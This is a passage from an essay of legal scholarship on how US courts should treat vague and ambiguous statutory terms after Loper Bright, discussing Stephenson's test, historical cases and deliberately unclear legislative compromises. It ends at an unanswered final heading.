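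The power to fill up details could be very broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), courts typically applied *Chevron* where Congress had given an agency general authority to make rules with the force of law. If that authority also brings a statute within the exception, most of the old deference returns under another name. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, predicted something similar in The New Digest's *Chevron By Any Other Name* and suggested calling it "Loper Bright delegation".

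Coglianese and Froomkin think the change is mostly one of vocabulary. They argue that the new framework would have produced the same result on the facts of *Chevron*, which they find very odd if the Court really overruled the case. This is less odd than it sounds, because Congress gave the EPA both the power to make rules and a loose definition of "source", and a judge could reasonably see a delegation in the two together. Roberts could accept that and still object to a doctrine that found a delegation in every other gap. He also left the result in *Chevron* standing as a precedent.

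Some judges would instead require clearer evidence of delegation. *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran, 2026) describes an opinion by Judge John Bush in a case about a regulation that the Supreme Court had upheld years before. Bush and his two colleagues agreed that the precedent bound them, but he added that without it he would have accepted only a delegation that Congress had clearly connected to a specific term or provision. That test is stricter than anything Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright*, because a judge looking for the best reading of a statute will accept a delegation that is merely more likely than not.

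The results so far suggest that courts have ended up somewhere between relabeling deference and deciding cases afresh. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), which supports regulation, studied lower-court cases from the first fourteen months after the ruling. Agencies won 57 percent of them, against roughly 70 percent under *Chevron*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) welcomes the fall as the ruling's intended effect. If courts had only relabeled deference, one would expect almost no change in the win rate. But the fall is much smaller than the difference Barnett and Walker found between win rates with deference and under fresh review. Both comparisons are rough, since a change in doctrine also changes which disputes people bring to court.

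The exception for flexible terms comes closest to treating a whole kind of gap as a delegation, since "appropriate" is clearly a vague term. But it is consistent with Roberts's view that no gap delegates by itself, because the delegation comes from the instruction as a whole. If the council orders the parks department to set "appropriate" opening hours, the natural reading is that the department is to judge what is appropriate. A ban on vehicles contains no such instruction. Both statutes Roberts cited as examples of flexible terms refer to the judgment or finding of the EPA's administrator.

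However, he did not say whether a statute needs to name an official in this way, or which other words qualify. It is hard to see why "appropriate" should leave an agency flexibility and "substantial" should not. "Distinct", in the squirrel case, is even harder to classify, because it describes a group of animals but has to be applied with a purpose in mind. Stephenson would treat imprecise terms in general as implicit delegations when an agency has to apply them.

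A flexible term can also raise other questions. Merrill pointed out that an agency with power to set "reasonable" rates must decide whether a reasonable rate includes a return for risk, which looks like a question of law. The Federal Communications Commission faced a similar question, how to define a market, when it reviewed its broadcast ownership rules under a statute that told it to keep those still "necessary in the public interest". Broadcasters objected that the commission's definition was too narrow, but a federal appeals court rejected the objection. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the judges cited *Loper Bright* both for their duty to police the limits of the agency's authority and for the agency's discretion within them. Such limits can constrain an agency. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), from which Roberts took the phrase about flexibility, the Court ruled against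 the agency for treating cost as irrelevant when it decided whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary".

Courts may also defer to agencies on vague terms by a route that Roberts did not include among his exceptions. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the National Labor Relations Board's finding that men who sold newspapers were "employees" with a right to bargain collectively. Roberts did not reject that decision, explaining that applying the statute's term was closely tied to the board's findings of fact. But a ruling on whether bicycles are vehicles could be described either as an interpretation of "vehicle" or as an application of the word to bicycles. In a challenge to federal appliance standards, tracked on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* page, the gas industry asked the Supreme Court whether judges may defer to an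 agency's application of a statute when nobody disputes the facts. In June 2026 the government conceded that the ruling in its favor was mistaken, and the Court sent the case back without answering the question.

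## The view that vague terms delegate and ambiguous ones do not

Lawyers who distinguish vague terms from ambiguous ones would answer the gas industry's question by saying that judges often may defer to an agency's application of a statute. Applying a vague word requires drawing a line, and in their view Congress leaves that line to the agency when it writes such a word and puts the agency in charge of applying it. They would not let the agency choose between two meanings of an ambiguous sentence, since Congress presumably meant one of them.

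Several answers about whether cargo bikes are allowed in the park would be faithful to a ban on "vehicles". But if the ordinance directs delivery vans to the "bank" and the council meant the savings bank, a parks department that sends them to the river has misread the ordinance, even if its traffic plan is sensible.

### One meaning or a range

Hoopes illustrates the difference with two disputes that the Supreme Court analyzed under the same doctrine. In one, Congress had told local governments to act on applications for wireless antennas "within a reasonable period of time", and the Federal Communications Commission had set a ninety-day limit for some applications. No judge could have derived ninety days from the word "reasonable", and in 2013 the Court held that the commission was entitled to deference.

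In the other, workers in their forties complained that General Dynamics had kept retirement health benefits only for colleagues over fifty. Federal law forbids discrimination because of a worker's "age", and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took the younger workers' side. If "age" means the number of years a person has lived, favoring the old is as illegal as favoring the young. If it means old age, only the older worker has a claim. In 2004 the Court ruled against the workers because it found the statute clear. Hoopes thinks the statute was unclear but that judges should still have decided the question without deferring to the Commission.

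He gives two reasons for doubting that Congress wants agencies to settle ambiguities. One is that drafters usually fail to notice them. Psychologists have found that readers unconsciously weigh the possible meanings of a sentence and settle on the most likely one, so many never realize there was a choice. Writers are even less likely to notice, because someone who writes that a boy saw a man with a telescope already knows who was holding it. A drafter who has not noticed an ambiguity cannot use it to delegate a question unless she has a general wish for agencies to resolve every ambiguity, and the congressional staff whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed reported that ambiguity often does not signal a wish to delegate.

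The other reason is that an agency can make a bigger mistake with an ambiguous term than with a vague one. An agency that picks ninety days when Congress would have preferred eighty has got a detail wrong, but one that reads a law for older workers as a ban on treating them better than younger ones may have reversed the law.

A legislator who stops to think about a vague word can see that it leaves a question open. Hoopes supposes that if each of the 535 members of Congress listed the businesses that count as "industrial activity", every list would differ. The members would also know that new industries would appear and that somebody would have to classify them.

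Hoopes stresses that an ambiguous provision cannot have both its meanings at once, but a vague provision cannot have two cut-offs at once either. An application that has waited 85 days is either late or not. A court must settle on one answer, but that does not show that Congress supplied it. A better reason for treating the two differently is that the rest of a statute usually contains clues to which of two meanings a word has and almost never contains clues to a number. Congress gave such a clue in the age case by opening the law with findings about the troubles of older workers. A judge could not work out from context whether a reasonable wait is 85 days or 90.

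Others had made similar proposals while *Chevron* was still law. Herz (2015), in *Chevron Is Dead; Long Live Chevron*, used the distinction between ambiguity and vagueness to argue for rethinking the doctrine. Brian Slocum, whom Stephenson counts in the same group, reported in 2018 that linguists recognize other categories besides these two. They include polysemy, where a word has several related senses (you can knock on a door or walk through one), and generality, where a word such as "parent" leaves out a detail without being unclear.

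### The railway's coal

Judges sorted questions in much this way for decades before *Chevron*, without the linguists' vocabulary. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Seaboard Air Line Railway wanted to escape federal regulation of coal sales. The Bituminous Coal Act exempted coal that its producer consumed, and Seaboard burned coal from mines that it controlled through elaborate contracts. Seaboard leased the land and mineral rights, and a contractor leased the machinery, ran the mine, bore the risks and delivered the whole output to Seaboard at a fixed price per ton.

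Both sides agreed on these facts but disagreed about whether they made Seaboard the "producer". The Court observed that a company that digs coal from its own land with its own employees plainly produces it, that a company that buys coal from a stranger plainly does not, and that there are "innumerable variations" between the two. Congress had given federal coal regulators the job of ruling on exemptions, so the Court accepted their refusal to exempt Seaboard without deciding for itself what a producer was.

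The Court did not defer to the regulators on another of Seaboard's arguments, that no "sale" had occurred because Seaboard already owned the coal when the contractor handed it over. Whether a sale under the Act requires a transfer of ownership is a yes-or-no question, and the justices answered it themselves, though they reached the same conclusion as the regulators.

*NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944) followed the same order. The newspaper publisher argued that "employee" in the National Labor Relations Act had its common-law meaning, which would exclude independent contractors. The Court rejected that argument on its own reading of the Act. It still had to consider whether these vendors, who sold papers on the streets of Los Angeles, were employees under the Act, but it asked only whether the labor board's answer to that question had "a reasonable basis in law".

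Three years later the Packard car company argued that its foremen could not be employees, because the Act counted anyone acting in an employer's interest as an employer. The Court called this a "naked question of law" and decided it against Packard without deference. Congress then amended the Act to exclude both independent contractors and supervisors, which undid the results in both cases. This is only one statute, but it fits the sorting view fairly well, because Congress answered the two either-or questions itself and left the board to continue deciding who else was an employee.

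The distinction briefly resurfaced after *Chevron*, in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). People with a "well-founded fear" of persecution may seek asylum in the United States, but immigration officials had been requiring applicants to show that persecution was more likely than not, which was the test under a separate provision for a different form of protection. Justice Stevens, who had written *Chevron*, held that the two tests were different. Whether they differed was, he wrote, "a pure question of statutory construction for the courts to decide". But he left officials to work out, case by case, what a well-founded fear was.

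Justice Scalia agreed with the result but attacked the passage about pure questions as a threat to *Chevron*. According to Hoopes, Scalia's view lost in that case but later prevailed, probably because the Court never defined a pure question.

### Stephenson's test

Stephenson would revive the older law, which he calls the Gray doctrine, and use it to decide which gaps count as delegations after *Loper Bright*. A court would ask whether Congress gave the agency power to take some binding action, such as granting a permit or imposing a penalty, and whether the agency has to apply an imprecise term to take it. If both are true, the court would presume that Congress left the agency to draw the term's boundary, and would check only that the agency drew it reasonably. The agency must also have acted through a fairly formal process, so an opinion letter would not qualify.

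Judges decide the questions they can answer by studying a statute's words and structure, however hard those questions are. Such questions usually have only a few possible answers. Examples include whether a word is a term of art, which nouns a modifier applies to, whether a list is complete, and whether a word means the same thing in two sections. The judge also decides whether the agency must consider or must ignore a factor, while the agency decides how much weight a permitted factor deserves.

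This covers much more than the flexible terms, such as "appropriate", for which Roberts made an exception. Most of the old cases involved words with a fairly definite core meaning, including "periodical", "area", "purchaser" and "member of a crew".

Stephenson also argues from history that the test is lawful. Soon after Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, the Justice Department wrote that the Act restated the existing law of judicial review, and nearly all scholars who wrote about it at the time agreed. If they were right, the law the Act restated included *Gray* and *Hearst*. But Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that the Court had applied those cases inconsistently, quoting a 1955 article by Bernard Schwartz on the "embarrassingly large number" of decisions that departed from them. Stephenson found that Schwartz went on to explain most of the departures. Often the agency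 had held no formal hearing, or its answer had been unreasonable. Roberts's single example, a wartime price-control case, involved a ruling issued without a hearing. Stephenson concedes that the justices never stated the doctrine as tidily as he does, and that a few decisions may not fit it.

### Four disputes

Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* described four disputes in which courts had deferred to an agency under *Chevron*, and Stephenson redecides each under his test.

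A drug company wanted the Food and Drug Administration to classify glatiramer acetate, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, as a biological product, a class that includes any "protein". The agency had defined a protein as a chain of amino acids with a "specific, defined sequence" and a minimum length of about forty. Scientific definitions differ on whether a defined sequence is essential, but Stephenson would still have a judge decide whether the statute requires one. In this drug, some patterns recur from batch to batch, but the chains are never identical. If the statute does require a defined sequence, the agency would decide whether the drug's sequence is defined enough.

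The same would be true of the minimum length, which the agency chose because it wanted a bright line. Everyone may agree that one amino acid is not a protein and that a chain of 300 is long enough, but legal interpretation cannot determine the right cutoff between them.

The squirrel case was about the meaning of "distinct". The Fish and Wildlife Service required a population to be both separate from the rest of its species and significant to it, and refused to protect the Washington squirrels because it did not consider them significant. Conservation groups argued that a separate population is distinct, whatever its importance. "Distinct" can mean either separate or notable, so Stephenson would have a judge choose the meaning. The service would then decide how separate or how notable a population has to be, and how to balance the two if both count.

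Medicare's "geographic area" is the simplest of the four. The health department used the metropolitan areas that the White House budget office draws up for other purposes, and admitted that they matched local labor markets imperfectly. The court found only that an area had to be small enough to reflect local wages and large enough to average the costs of several hospitals. Stephenson sees no separate meanings for a judge to choose between, so the department would still win, as it did under *Chevron*.

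Air tour companies at the Grand Canyon wanted regulators to measure "natural quiet" by asking visitors. Surveys had found that 34 percent of visitors heard aircraft and only 5 percent were annoyed by them. The regulators instead counted any aircraft noise that raised the sound level by three decibels, which they took to be the smallest change a person can hear. In Stephenson's view, a judge should decide whether quiet is a matter of decibels or of annoyance, and whether it matters how many people visit the noisy parts of the park. The regulators could then choose whether to set the threshold at 3 or 3.6 decibels, and whether to protect half the park or 40 percent of it.

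These results answer the suspicion that sorting would bring back *Chevron* under another name. In the protein, squirrel and canyon cases, the parties argued largely about a question that Stephenson gives to judges. But the canyon case also exposes a weakness in the test. The choice between decibels and annoyance as the measure of quiet probably involves more policy than the choice between thresholds of 3 and 3.6, and the words "natural quiet" help a judge little more with the first choice than with the second. Stephenson gives the first to judges because it has two possible answers, but that doesn't guarantee that legal analysis can find the right one.

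### The case that started it

*Chevron* itself is hard to classify as a case of vagueness or ambiguity. Hoopes calls "stationary source" vague, and says that Congress left the term undefined because it understood that the EPA would write regulations about it. But the two sides in the lawsuit disagreed over whether the term meant the whole plant or each polluting device, rather than over a borderline object. A judge could have settled that question by choosing one of the two readings, which by Hoopes's own account is characteristic of ambiguity. Under Stephenson's test, too, the question looks like one for the court.

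But there is a good argument that the EPA was choosing a point on a scale, much as the health department did when it chose metropolitan areas. A plant contains boilers, buildings that hold several boilers, and groups of buildings, and the statute's phrase "building, structure, facility, or installation" fits units of several sizes. The EPA's 1980 rule supports this argument, since it had counted both the plant and its parts and so matched neither of the two readings.

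The term was therefore probably vague, or at least open to more readings than the litigants proposed. This tends to be hard to notice in a lawsuit, because each side proposes one reading and the judge sees only those two.

### Slips and collisions

The sorting view is most convincing for plain drafting mistakes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance on an exchange "established by the State". Many states never set one up, so the federal health department ran exchanges for them. The Internal Revenue Service, which had authority to write regulations for the tax credit, allowed the credit in those states too. In *King v. Burwell* (2015) the Supreme Court agreed, holding, as Herz records, that an exchange set up by the federal department qualified as one established by a state. Roberts, writing for the majority, blamed "inartful drafting" and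 relied on the structure of the whole law, since the insurance markets in those states might have collapsed without the credits. Scalia dissented because he thought the phrase clearly excluded federal exchanges.

The Court reached its result without deferring to the tax agency. Roberts thought Congress would not have left a question of "deep economic and political significance" to an agency without saying so, especially one with no expertise in health insurance.

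A judge who distinguished vague terms from ambiguous ones would not have needed that reason, because she would have decided the question herself however many people it affected. The phrase either covered federal exchanges or did not, so nobody had to draw a line. If the wording was a slip, Congress can hardly have meant it to delegate the question to the tax authorities.

Conflicting provisions are harder cases. *Scialabba v. Cuellar de Osorio* (2014) concerned children who were included in a parent's application for a family visa and turned 21 during the years-long wait. The opening words of the provision Congress wrote for such children seemed to cover all of them. But the relief it offered, automatic conversion of the petition to another visa category, made sense only for those who did not need a new relative to sponsor them. The immigration appeals board limited relief to that group.

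Kagan, writing for three justices, thought that the two halves of the provision conflicted and deferred to the board's way of reconciling them. Roberts and Scalia also sided with the board but rejected her reasoning. Roberts wrote that a direct conflict is not an ambiguity, and that *Chevron* did not allow an agency to "repair a statute that does not make sense". He saw no conflict, only some uncertainty about which petitions could convert automatically. Four justices dissented, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that a court could read the two halves together in favor of all the children.

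Stephenson would have judges decide which of two conflicting provisions prevails. That makes sense if careful reading can reconcile the provisions, as both Roberts and Sotomayor believed. But if they really contradict each other, there is no meaning left to find, and a judge who prefers one is making policy, just as the board would be. Roberts's remark suggests this too, since only Congress can properly repair a senseless statute.

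### Do legislators use vagueness to hand over decisions?

The legal argument rests partly on the linguistic claim that lawmakers use vague words in order to pass decisions to someone else. Philosophers disagree about this. Scott Soames defends the claim, arguing that a vague term settles the clear cases and leaves the borderline ones undecided, which gives judges and officials power to settle them in light of the law's purpose. Timothy Endicott also thinks vagueness is useful for allocating power, and adds that a precise rule can be more arbitrary than a vague one. Jeremy Waldron focuses more on the citizen. He argues that a rule requiring drivers to go at a reasonable speed guides them by making them think about the road in front of them. If he is right, people subject to a vague law, such as drivers, often have to exercise judgment before any agency does.

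Roy Sorensen has argued that vagueness has no function in law. He believes that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. A true borderline question then has an answer, but delegating it to an official does no good because the official cannot know the answer either. Delegation is useful when somebody else is better placed to answer a question, as when a legislature leaves it to engineers to find out whether a bridge is safe, but such questions are not borderline in Sorensen's sense.

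Hrafn Asgeirsson thinks Endicott and Waldron credit vagueness with the benefits of a closely related feature. To decide whether a speed is reasonable, you have to weigh the weather, the traffic and the urgency of the trip, and there is no formula for how much of one makes up for how much of another. Asgeirsson thinks such words are useful to lawmakers more because they require this weighing than because their boundaries are unclear. This matters for the sorting view because it suggests that vague words differ in whether they require weighing. Applying "distinct" to squirrels does, but "tall" in a building code depends on one measurement, and a drafter who wrote it may simply have neglected to put in a number.

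Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, doubts that the choice between theories of vagueness matters as much to legal philosophy as people commonly think. He seems to be right about delegation. A parks department that cannot find the boundary of "vehicle" has to pick one, whether the boundary is hidden or never existed. Whether the council wanted the department to make that choice is a separate question about the council.

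### Where sorting breaks down

Many words are both vague and ambiguous. "Distinct" has two meanings, and each has borderline cases. Even if a judge decided that the council meant a river bank, somebody would still have to decide how far from the water a van could stop, because a river bank has no sharp upper edge. This overlap is only a limited problem for the view, since a court can take the questions in turn, as it did in *Hearst*, but it shows that the classification should apply to questions rather than words. Stephenson avoids the terms "vague" and "ambiguous" in his test, partly because most judges use them interchangeably, and partly because some words have several separate meanings that lie at different distances from a core and fit neither label well.

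A more troubling problem is that a lawyer can restate almost any question of degree as a choice between two readings. For example, deciding whether 39 amino acids are enough to make a protein means drawing a line, but a lawyer can turn this into the yes-or-no question of whether "protein" in the statute implies a minimum length of forty. Lawyers can do the same with Stephenson's division between factors and weights. A group that thinks the wildlife service gave too little weight to genetic differences will argue that the law requires the service to consider them. Stephenson does address the opposite trick, in which an agency "considers" a factor but gives it almost no weight, and says a court could reject that as unreasonable.

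A judge can see through the restated question by asking whether anything in the statute could answer it. Nothing in the statute favors 39 over 40, for example. But she is then asking whether the legal materials leave the question unanswered, not what form the gap takes. That is close to what courts asked at the first step of *Chevron*, and judges often disagreed about it. Unlike *Chevron*, sorting vague terms from ambiguous ones still requires her to adopt whichever of two readings the materials favor, even slightly. How reliably judges can make these distinctions is an empirical question.

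The biggest problem for the view, as worded in the heading, is that courts draw vague lines themselves whenever no agency has the job. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 created an administrator who could investigate and sue employers but could not decide cases. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a company's firefighters claimed overtime for nights they spent waiting on the premises. The Court said the administrator's opinion deserved respect but left judges to decide what counted as working time. That same year, in *Hearst*, it deferred to the labor board on who counts as an employee, which is just as much a matter of degree.

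Congress did something similar on a larger scale in the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade." Judges have been working out what that phrase means since 1890. Hoopes reports that the legal scholar Cynthia Farina used this example against *Chevron*. If Congress trusts judges with so broad a phrase, it is not generally reluctant to let them interpret broad language.

These statutes support Roberts's point that unclear words alone give an agency no authority. Sunstein once wrote that unclear terms always delegate to either an agency or a court. Stephenson's test can accommodate this point, because it starts from an agency's power to take binding action and uses the vague word only to work out what that power includes. His position is therefore more defensible than the bare claim that vague terms delegate, and closer to that of Merrill, who looked for signs of delegation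 in the rest of the statute. The two would still disagree about many cases, since Stephenson presumes delegation when an agency has that power and the wording is imprecise, and a judge who follows Roberts may want to see more.

### The Supreme Court since *Loper Bright*

In May 2025 the Court moved partway toward Stephenson's view. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act required the federal board that approved the line to prepare a "detailed" statement of its environmental effects. An appeals court ruled that the board should have looked harder at the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated that judges decide what a statute means, but told them to defer to an agency on whether a statement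 is detailed enough, which effects are "significant" and which alternatives are "feasible".

None of those words was among Roberts's examples of flexible terms, and all of them are much narrower than "appropriate". Kavanaugh justified the deference by treating the agency's choices as largely factual. Stephenson finds this implausible, because whether a report is detailed enough is a question about how a legal standard applies to the report. He would have preferred the Court to explain that Congress left the agency to decide how much detail is enough, which would carry over more easily to other statutes. The ruling may also not extend as far as its language suggests. The environmental act governs how much an agency must study before it acts, not what it may do afterwards, so a court gives up less by deferring there than by deferring on the meaning of "employee".

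*Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* came closer to the gas industry's question. A man seeking asylum described threats and assaults he had suffered in El Salvador. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that the incidents were not severe or frequent enough to amount to "persecution", and the appeals board agreed. His lawyers argued that *Loper Bright* requires courts to decide for themselves whether undisputed facts meet a legal standard. The government answered that such rulings are mostly factual, and that fresh review would have courts second-guessing nearly every federal agency decision.

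In March 2026 the Court ruled for the government, holding that a court must accept the board's conclusion about persecution unless the evidence would compel any reasonable person to reach the opposite one. Stephenson's test would probably have produced the same result, because how much mistreatment amounts to persecution is a question of degree. But the justices based their decision on the immigration statute, in which Congress told courts how closely to review the board's findings. They did not hold that a vague term in another statute gives an agency the same latitude, and the appliance case, three months later, left that question open.

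## Deliberately unclear compromises

Hoopes and Stephenson classify gaps by their form, but a gap left by deliberate compromise seems to imply delegation whatever its form. Council members who disagreed about bicycles and all voted for "vehicle" knew that someone would have to settle the question later. Justice Stevens described a similar compromise in *Chevron*, supposing that members on each side of a deadlocked Congress had taken their chances with the agency. By contrast, the council that wrote about the "bank" never noticed its mistake, so it cannot have meant anyone to correct it.

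Legislators sometimes leave wording unclear for reasons other than disagreement. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* argues that legislators stop polishing a bill once they would gain more by spending the next hour on something else. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations*, lists this saving of effort as one benefit of ambiguity, along with flexibility and easier compromise. Legislators who want flexibility probably want somebody to use it. It is much less clear what legislators want from an ambiguous compromise, because the two sides hope for opposite results.

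### Two sides of a bet

Suppose every member of the park's council wants to ban cars, but half also want to ban bicycles and the other half want to allow them. Score having no rule as 0 points. Banning cars is worth 4 points to every member, and the bicycle decision adds 6 points for members who get their way and subtracts 6 for those who don't. Either clear rule therefore gives half the council 10 points and the other half −2. Neither can pass, because the half that loses on bicycles would prefer no rule and vote against it.

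Now suppose the draft bans "vehicles", and let *p* be the chance that whoever applies the word will keep bicycles out. The members against bicycles can expect 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points, or 12*p* − 2. The members for bicycles can expect 10 − 12*p*. Both figures are positive if *p* is between one sixth and five sixths, so the whole council votes for the unclear rule in that range.

| Expected decider | Chance that bicycles stay out | Members against bicycles expect | Members for bicycles expect | Does the rule pass? |
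|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge whose view nobody can guess | 50% | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A parks department that leans against bicycles | 70% | 6.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| A parks department whose commissioner hates bicycles | 90% | 8.8 | −0.8 | No |

The rule passes unanimously whether the members expect a judge or a department that leans against bicycles to interpret it, so someone who knows only that the council chose unclear wording on purpose cannot tell which it expected. But who interprets the rule matters a great deal to the members. If they voted expecting a judge, and a court later lets the hostile commissioner decide, the members who favor bicycles are stuck with a deal they would have refused.

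The two halves can disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 5.2 points, although at least one must be wrong. Overconfidence therefore makes unclear clauses easier to pass.

Some members may not care about the later decision. Grundfest and Pritchard (2002) point out in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders* that legislators on both sides of a well-crafted ambiguity can claim victory, and that the claims stay credible as long as courts disagree. If claiming victory is worth even one point, the members for bicycles would accept the hostile commissioner after all. Legislators with this motive do best if nobody ever decides the question, so it would be odd to infer from their votes that they had entrusted it to someone.

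A compromise might therefore show that legislators chose the agency, that they chose the courts, or that they chose no one in particular.

### The agency

The evidence that compromises leave questions to agencies is mixed. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, asked 137 congressional staffers, most of them lawyers, which gaps drafters mean agencies to fill. A few said that they sometimes have to "punt", or that they leave language ambiguous when they cannot agree. These answers support Stevens's guess to some extent. So does the finding that 99 percent of the staffers named the need for consensus as a cause of ambiguity.

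However, only 28 percent said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps on major policy questions, while nearly all said so about implementation details. Legislators presumably deadlock over major questions more often than over details. One staffer said that where there is more consensus, drafters can write less precisely and leave more to an agency. This is only one person's remark, but it makes sense, because members who agree on the goal have less to fear from an agency's choices than members who are fighting over it.

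### Landgraf and the courts

The best evidence that legislators sometimes leave a compromise to judges is the Supreme Court's decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A coworker repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at the factory where she worked. After she reported him, the company reprimanded and transferred him, and four days later she quit. A trial judge found that the harassment was serious but not bad enough to have forced her out of her job. Federal law at the time offered her no money in that situation.

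While Barbara Landgraf's appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let victims of intentional job discrimination recover damages and demand a jury trial. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the new provisions applied to her case.

A 1990 bill would have expressly applied the damages section to older cases. The president vetoed it, partly because of what he called its "unfair retroactivity rules", and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The 1991 Act contained no such provision. It was to "take effect upon enactment", and two narrow clauses exempted particular past cases and conduct.

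Stevens, again writing for the Court, thought that dropping the provision was probably one of the compromises that got the bill passed, and that legislators had "agreed to disagree" rather than overlooked the issue. He wrote that it was "highly probable" that Congress saw the matter "as an open issue to be resolved by the courts".

Supporters and opponents of retroactivity could also each hope that judges would follow the precedent that favored them. A 1974 decision had directed courts to apply the law in force when they decide a case, which favored retroactivity, but a 1988 decision had barred them from applying a law to past events unless its language required that.

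The deadlock resembled the one Stevens had imagined in *Chevron*, but the surrounding law differed. Workers sue for damages in court, and judges already had their own doctrine about when new laws apply to past events. In *Chevron*, the EPA had the job of writing regulations for the permit program. In both cases, the natural body to settle the question was the one that already applied the provision.

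Landgraf is also better evidence of disagreement than of a choice to delegate. The veto and the missing provision show that members were divided, but not that anyone wanted judges to decide, since courts would face the question whatever Congress wanted. Stevens himself found no evidence that members believed they had tacitly agreed on retroactivity.

The Court settled the open question by applying the old presumption against retroactive laws, not by choosing the policy it thought best, and Landgraf lost. Stevens said the presumption gives legislators a "predictable background rule". It also makes this sort of compromise harder to reach, because a supporter of retroactivity who knows that courts will read an unclear clause against her has no reason to accept one in exchange for her vote.

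Three justices agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. Justice Scalia, writing for them, thought that only a statute's text could express a clear intention, and he noted that the majority had cited a senator's speech to show that senators' speeches about the Act were unreliable. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented because he thought the text did answer the question, since the clauses exempting past cases would have been pointless unless the rest of the Act applied to pending cases. Blackmun found a meaning in the text even though legislators had plainly failed to agree, which supports Chief Justice Roberts's later claim that a statute can have a best reading whatever legislators wanted. However, the other eight justices rejected Blackmun's reading.

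### How strong is "strong"?

*Landgraf* concerned a missing provision, but legislators can also compromise by choosing a word that both sides can accept. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act to discourage weak shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud by companies. Under the Act, a shareholder's complaint had to set out facts giving rise to a "strong inference" that the defendant had acted with the required state of mind, roughly an intent to deceive. Congress did not define "strong". Grundfest and Pritchard report that key figures in the legislative process, representing opposed interest groups, explained the standard in inconsistent ways.

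They chose this clause to test whether legislators can write words that keep judges from finding a single meaning. They describe a contest between the two branches. Judges have rules for extracting one meaning from an unclear text, and if the rules worked perfectly, unclear wording would be useless for compromise. Legislators therefore have a reason to find wording that the rules can't resolve, and judges can respond by improving their methods. Some judges may not want to, since an unclear statute leaves them more discretion.

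Theory alone cannot determine whether judges can settle the meaning of language that Congress made deliberately unclear, so Grundfest and Pritchard looked for a case with many independent readings of the same words. The Supreme Court rarely interprets the same language twice, and there are too few appeals courts for statistical analysis. But trial judges had interpreted the "strong inference" clause repeatedly before any higher court bound them. Quick agreement on one reading would mean that the judges' methods had worked, and continued disagreement that Congress had managed to be obscure.

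By that measure, the compromise succeeded for about twelve years. According to *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the clause was supposed to make the law uniform but produced "disarray" among the appeals courts. That disagreement does not prove that legislators planned it, since a vague word like "strong" would divide judges even if Congress had not meant it to be vague. The conflicting explanations that lawmakers gave before the vote are better evidence that the vagueness was deliberate.

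The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Shareholders had accused Tellabs and several of its executives of deceiving investors about the value of its stock. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the federal appeals court in Chicago revived it, saying it was enough that a reasonable person could infer an intent to deceive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, rejected that test as too weak to be faithful to the Act and held that the inference must be "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent explanation.

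Both sides in Congress had accepted a clause requiring a "strong" inference, so the Court had good grounds for rejecting a test that almost any plausible complaint could pass. The statute gives much less support for choosing "at least as compelling" over "more compelling". Justices Scalia and Alito would have required the guilty explanation to be more likely than the innocent one. Congress had not specified how strong the inference must be, so the Court had to choose the threshold.

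Nobody argued from this that the Securities and Exchange Commission should choose the threshold. Judges decide whether a complaint is good enough for a lawsuit to go ahead. Had Congress put the same two words into a provision that the commission enforces through its own hearings, Stephenson would probably have let the commission draw the line. The difference would have come from the job Congress gave the commission, since the compromise would have been the same.

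### Interviews in the Senate

*The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (Nourse and Schacter 2002) provides direct evidence of what drafters think they are doing. Nourse and Schacter interviewed eighteen lawyers, sixteen on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate office of professional drafters. They asked each to describe a recent piece of drafting and say whether it was typical.

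The lawyers Nourse and Schacter interviewed said that staff, and to a lesser extent lobbyists, write most of the wording. Sometimes a group of staffers works over a draft carefully, and sometimes somebody writes a provision at the last minute on the Senate floor. The staffers valued clear language but found that deadlines and the need for compromise made some ambiguity unavoidable. Nourse and Schacter concluded that legislators care more about acting and reaching agreement than about clarity, which is what courts care about most.

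These answers explain why a clause is unclear but not who should clarify it. A staffer who needs more votes has the same reason to blur the wording whether an agency or a judge will interpret it later. This is the main evidence that many compromises involve no choice about who should interpret the clause.

The interviews also cast doubt on how carefully legislators calculate the bet. Grundfest and Pritchard assume that legislators, staffers and lobbyists know the judges' methods well. Nourse and Schacter found that drafters were generally familiar with the courts' rules but did little legal research on them and did not use them systematically. If so, legislators probably make bets, but often with only a rough idea of how the courts are likely to rule.

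The sample is only eighteen interviews and may not represent Congress as a whole. Judiciary Committee lawyers have a reputation for drafting better than most, so their ambiguities may be more often deliberate than those of other committees. Gluck and Bressman raised these limits, but their larger survey, which covered 26 committees in both chambers, confirmed most of the findings.

### Should courts enforce the bargain?

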